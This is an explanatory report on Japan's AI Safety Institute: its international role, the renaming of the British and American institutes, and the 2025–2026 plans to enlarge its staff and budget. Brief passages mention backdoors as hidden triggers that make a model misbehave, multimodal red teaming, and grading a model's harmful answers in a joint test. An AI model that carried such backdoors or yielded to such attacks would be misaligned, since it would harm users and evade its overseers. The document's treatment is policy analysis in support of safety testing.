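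The argument also does not carry over easily to the institute's guides, because the member was defending the state's freedom to investigate after something has gone wrong, whereas the guides are meant to find the fault before release. Government departments, hospitals and insurers could get companies to use the guides without penalties by refusing to buy systems that lack test results. Compulsory testing might also lead a company to do only what the checklist required, as one council member had warned about audits in 2023. Even the Liberal Democratic Party's December 2025 proposal to strengthen the institute relied on developers choosing to submit their models for testing.

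## How does Matsuo see Japan's place abroad, and how has the institute's role grown?

Matsuo thinks Japan is weak in digital technology but well placed in AI policy, somewhere between European regulation and the American emphasis on innovation. He has spoken about Japan's place in the world several times since 2024, each time without mentioning the institute. The government has decided that the institute, which has mostly written guides, should also test advanced models itself and grow from about 30 staff towards 200.

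### Matsuo's comparison of countries

When the moderator of the April 2024 roundtable asked Matsuo to compare Japan's approach with the European Union's, he said that the EU had taken a strong regulatory position and the United States was focusing on innovation, while Japan and Britain were striking a balance. This left Japan "in a very good position to make its presence felt", according to JEF. Matsuo added that AI policy everywhere is partly a matter of political appeal, and that Japan had to think about how to make its own policy work for the economy.

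He was gloomier about industry, saying Japan was "completely behind the rest of the world in the digital field". In his view, the winners build on the advantages they already have, while the loser has to keep making the best moves and wait for an opportunity. He thought a change of administration in Washington might give Japanese companies one.

The US administration did change in January 2025. By April 2026, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) classed American policy as non-regulation combined with export promotion in its plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). It also noted that the European Commission had announced a 16-month delay to its rules on high-risk AI. Matsuo's ordering of the US and Europe still holds, though Europe has softened its approach.

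Britain fits Matsuo's comparison with Japan less well. Ten months after he made it, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Japan and some sixty other countries and regions endorsed the final statement, while Britain joined the United States in opposing it, according to 内閣府's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. The two countries split over one declaration, however, and Japan later took Britain's institute as the benchmark for its own.

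Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, another government adviser, told the AI Strategy Expert Panel in September 2025 that Japan had earned international trust by mediating between American innovation and European regulation, according to minutes from the Cabinet Office (内閣府). Her claim goes further than Matsuo's, because he had said only that Japan's own policy was balanced.

### Asia and the Global South

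On 2 June 2025, in his closing remarks to the AI Strategy Council, Matsuo said it was important to build on the record of the Hiroshima AI Process while helping Asia and the Global South to train people and develop AI. His remark is a single sentence in the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, and he didn't say what form the help should take. Just before it, he had called for stronger AI development at home to eliminate Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what the country pays abroad for digital services and what it earns from them.

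By November 2025 the Hiroshima AI Process had spread well beyond the G7. The foreign ministry told the expert panel that month that 58 countries and regions belonged to the process's Friends Group, and that Indonesia and Egypt were the latest to join. The ministry was also working on AI with India and the Southeast Asian countries, and on training in Africa.

Matsuo returned to foreign relations at the panel's fourth meeting, on 9 April 2026, saying the AI strategy had to settle how Japan would build relations with the United States, the "middle powers" and the Global South. He also wanted the government to work out what it expected of domestic groups such as students, start-ups and local governments. He wanted it to organise its policy instruments too, such as laws, guidelines, qualifications, certification and subsidies, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府).

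The issue of foreign relations that he raised had already come up in that spring's consultations on the institute, when someone complained that Japan had no forum for deciding its position in international cooperation on AI. The Cabinet Office listed the comment in its plan, without naming the commenter, two days before Matsuo spoke.

The institute already does a little of what Matsuo asked for in June 2025. It has sent lecturers to courses run by JICA, Japan's development agency, and under the April 2026 plan it would give emerging countries technical help. Matsuo did not link his request to the institute's work in either June 2025 or April 2026.

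### The international network

The countries that founded safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit later formed a network through which they share methods and run joint tests. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office was calling it the AISI International Network and counted ten members, including the United States and the EU. Japan leads the network's work on joint testing.

In a joint test, several institutes examine the same model and compare results. Suppose Japanese and Korean testers each send a model 200 harmful requests in their own language, and the Japanese team counts 10 harmful answers while the Korean team counts 30. The model may be less safe in Korean, or the Korean team may have graded more strictly, counting answers that began with a refusal but then gave half the instructions. To find out, both teams grade the same 50 answers in translation. If they often disagree, they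 need a common grading rule before they can compare the model's safety in the two languages.

Japan's contribution to this international work has depended on other bodies. The National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and the AI Safety Institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. The Cabinet Office cited this as an example of weakness at the AI Safety Institute, which was using research institutes' results without directing their work.

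The institute also works with individual partners. On 8 and 9 October 2026, it held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart, attended by 30 people, 日本時事新聞 reported. The Koreans presented their work on multimodal red teaming, in which testers attack a model with inputs such as images as well as text.

### What changed when the British and American institutes took new names?

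Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the Cabinet Office, the British focus had shifted from qualities such as transparency and robustness towards the use of AI in crime, cyberattacks and chemical attacks. Broader research continued, and in July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced a fund of about ¥3 billion for research on keeping AI in line with human values.

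The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. Its focus shifted towards competitiveness and national security. This included evaluating AI systems from adversary countries and looking for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a system misbehave. Cooperation with Japan continued, and the United States signed memorandums with Japan and South Korea that covered industry standards.

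By November 2026 the American body had changed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Japan's institute, which had counted the American one among its first partners, can now learn less from it, at least through public channels.

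Japan has kept the word "safety" but moved in the same direction. The Cabinet Office devoted a page of its April 2026 plan to a report by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Anthropic had found that a group backed by the Chinese state was using Claude for cyberespionage, with people doing only 10 to 20% of the work.

### Who asked for a larger institute?

The expert panel discussed the institute's size before the prime minister did. On 4 November 2025 the law professor Naoto Ikegai proposed numerical targets for AI safety as well as for AI use and development, and suggested benchmarking the institute's budget and staffing against those of American and European bodies. Murakami, the institute's director, told the same meeting that it had fewer people than its British counterpart. She wanted it to keep up by working closely with experts in Japan and abroad.

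Matsuo did not explicitly address either point. Summing up, he said that numerical targets give policy momentum but need careful design and a way to check progress and make corrections. The panel had discussed targets for everything from AI use in ministries to economic growth, so his remark can't be read as an answer to Ikegai. He also said that Japan had made the best moves so far but now needed a strategy with a clearer direction, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府).

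Matsuo's main contribution was to propose six working groups to prepare for the period after the government adopted its first AI Basic Plan, and the panel agreed. The working group on carrying out the plan, evidently one of the six, examined the institute's future in February and March 2026.

On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers that anxiety about AI safety was rising. She asked them to bring people into the institute from every ministry, from industry and from universities, and to aim for a staff of 200, comparable to Britain's. She already knew the institute because she was minister for science and technology policy when it was founded.

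On the same day, a Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee published a proposal with a nearer goal of going from 30 people to 60. The subcommittee wanted the extra people so that developers around the world would commission the institute to test frontier models, the most capable ones, before release, and so that the institute would get better at evaluating cybersecurity. The institute would at first rely on other public bodies and private firms for the testing, and build up its own capacity later.

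Four days later the cabinet adopted the Basic Plan, which used the British institute as its benchmark and called for roughly doubling the staff at once. The passage appears in the panel's April 2026 papers from the Cabinet Office (内閣府). The doubling matches the party's figure, so it probably came from the politicians, although Ikegai had asked for foreign benchmarks six weeks earlier.

### The plan of April 2026

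The Cabinet Office published its detailed plan on 7 April 2026, with a comparison of the three institutes. The main figures were:

| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, some with other posts | over 200, including 90 specialists | about 30 (2024) |
| Target | 60, then 100 | 300 | 80 (2024) |
| Budget | ¥380 million (2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million at the start, about ¥20 billion | $10 million, about ¥1.5 billion (2024) |
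| Access to models | agreement with Anthropic on sharing methods | privileged access to leading models | agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing before release |

The Cabinet Office concluded that Japan had far fewer people and far less money than Britain or the United States. Its figures support this for Britain, but the American staff (according to a two-year-old figure) was about as small as Japan's. The Americans had an arrangement to test models before release, which Japan lacked.

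The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and had produced only guides for companies. NEC and other contractors had supplied a tool for automatically checking whether a model gives harmful answers. The Cabinet Office said the shortage was also why the institute had not analysed AI systems for backdoors or attempts to steer people's opinions.

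Under the plan, the institute has four kinds of work:

- It writes guidelines and benchmarks for newer systems, such as AI agents and robots, and for particular fields such as healthcare and finance.
- It builds a test environment and uses it to find out whether new models could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making chemical or biological weapons.
- It collects information about AI incidents and gives the state technical support when it investigates a case under the AI Act.
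- It works with foreign institutes and international organisations.

The second task is the real departure. The third brings the institute closer to enforcement, although the state would still carry out the investigation.

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, more than twenty times the previous year's ¥380 million. The money covers evaluation methods for Japanese-language output, checking tools for AI agents, research on robots that work beside people, and preparatory studies for testing frontier models before release. The staff is to reach 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029. Takaichi asked for 200, and the plan has no date for reaching that number.

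The institute's legal position was also unsettled. The ruling party wanted the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for it with the economy ministry, and wanted both to fund it regularly. Sharing responsibility requires a change in the law, and as of April the government had only promised to study the matter that spring. Regular funding matters more to the institute than the size of a single grant, because a supplementary budget is a poor basis for permanent jobs.

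### Developer agreements and the revised Basic Plan

The institute signed its agreement with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi. The institute and Anthropic agreed to share information about evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models. Under the April plan, however, the institute would test new products from companies it has such agreements with, and sign up more companies.

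The government released a draft revision of the Basic Plan on 19 June 2026, only six months after adopting the first version. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the draft proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers to counter misuse, such as cyberattacks using models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The government wanted to take public comments and then seek early cabinet approval. In October the chief cabinet secretary was still asking for a stronger institute.

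The British government also announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used in April, that is about ¥24 billion, nearly three times Japan's special grant.

### Can the enlargement work?

Hiring is the most immediate problem. A member of the working group said that when companies train people to build trustworthy AI, better-paying firms hire them away, and that the field needs a proper career path. The institute faces the same competition. The economy ministry responded by adjusting the pay rules to let it offer higher and more flexible salaries, and the April plan promises an organisation where researchers can advance their careers.

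The government also asked the ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for one or two years. That would supply almost half of the first increase, but few of these posts involve examining models. Three are for administration, one for foreign liaison, five for guidelines, data quality and certification, three for security, and one for surveying how people use AI. The Cabinet Office said the institute was separately hiring engineers, mainly researchers, and finding them will matter more than reaching a total of 60.

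More staff won't give the institute access to models, because it can't compel developers to submit them. A company that has already had its model tested in Britain and the United States may see little reason for a third test. Japan's best option is to offer something the others don't. A good test of how a model behaves in Japanese could be useful to a developer that wants to sell in Japan, and the government has made such tests a priority. Developers would be harder to persuade that Japan should repeat tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, areas where Britain has more specialists and a head start of several years.

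Some members of the working group doubted that the institute could do everything expected of it. One asked how much it could achieve by a given date even with more resources, and suggested that the Cabinet Office's AI policy office might have to take over explaining AI risks to the public. Another doubt was whether the institute should go beyond technical support on national security. The government kept security in the institute's remit, in consultation with the defence ministry, the police and the national security secretariat, and with security clearances to protect the information.

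Independence is a further difficulty. The Cabinet Office calls the institute a neutral public third party, but also says the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Murakami told the panel in November 2025 that the real aim was to strengthen Japan by speeding up innovation. Neutrality is compatible with promoting AI as long as testing makes people more willing to use it, but the two conflict when a test goes badly for a company whose cooperation the institute needs. Under the plan, the institute passes technical information to others so that they can keep dangerous products off the market, but the plan contains no rule on publishing the test results.
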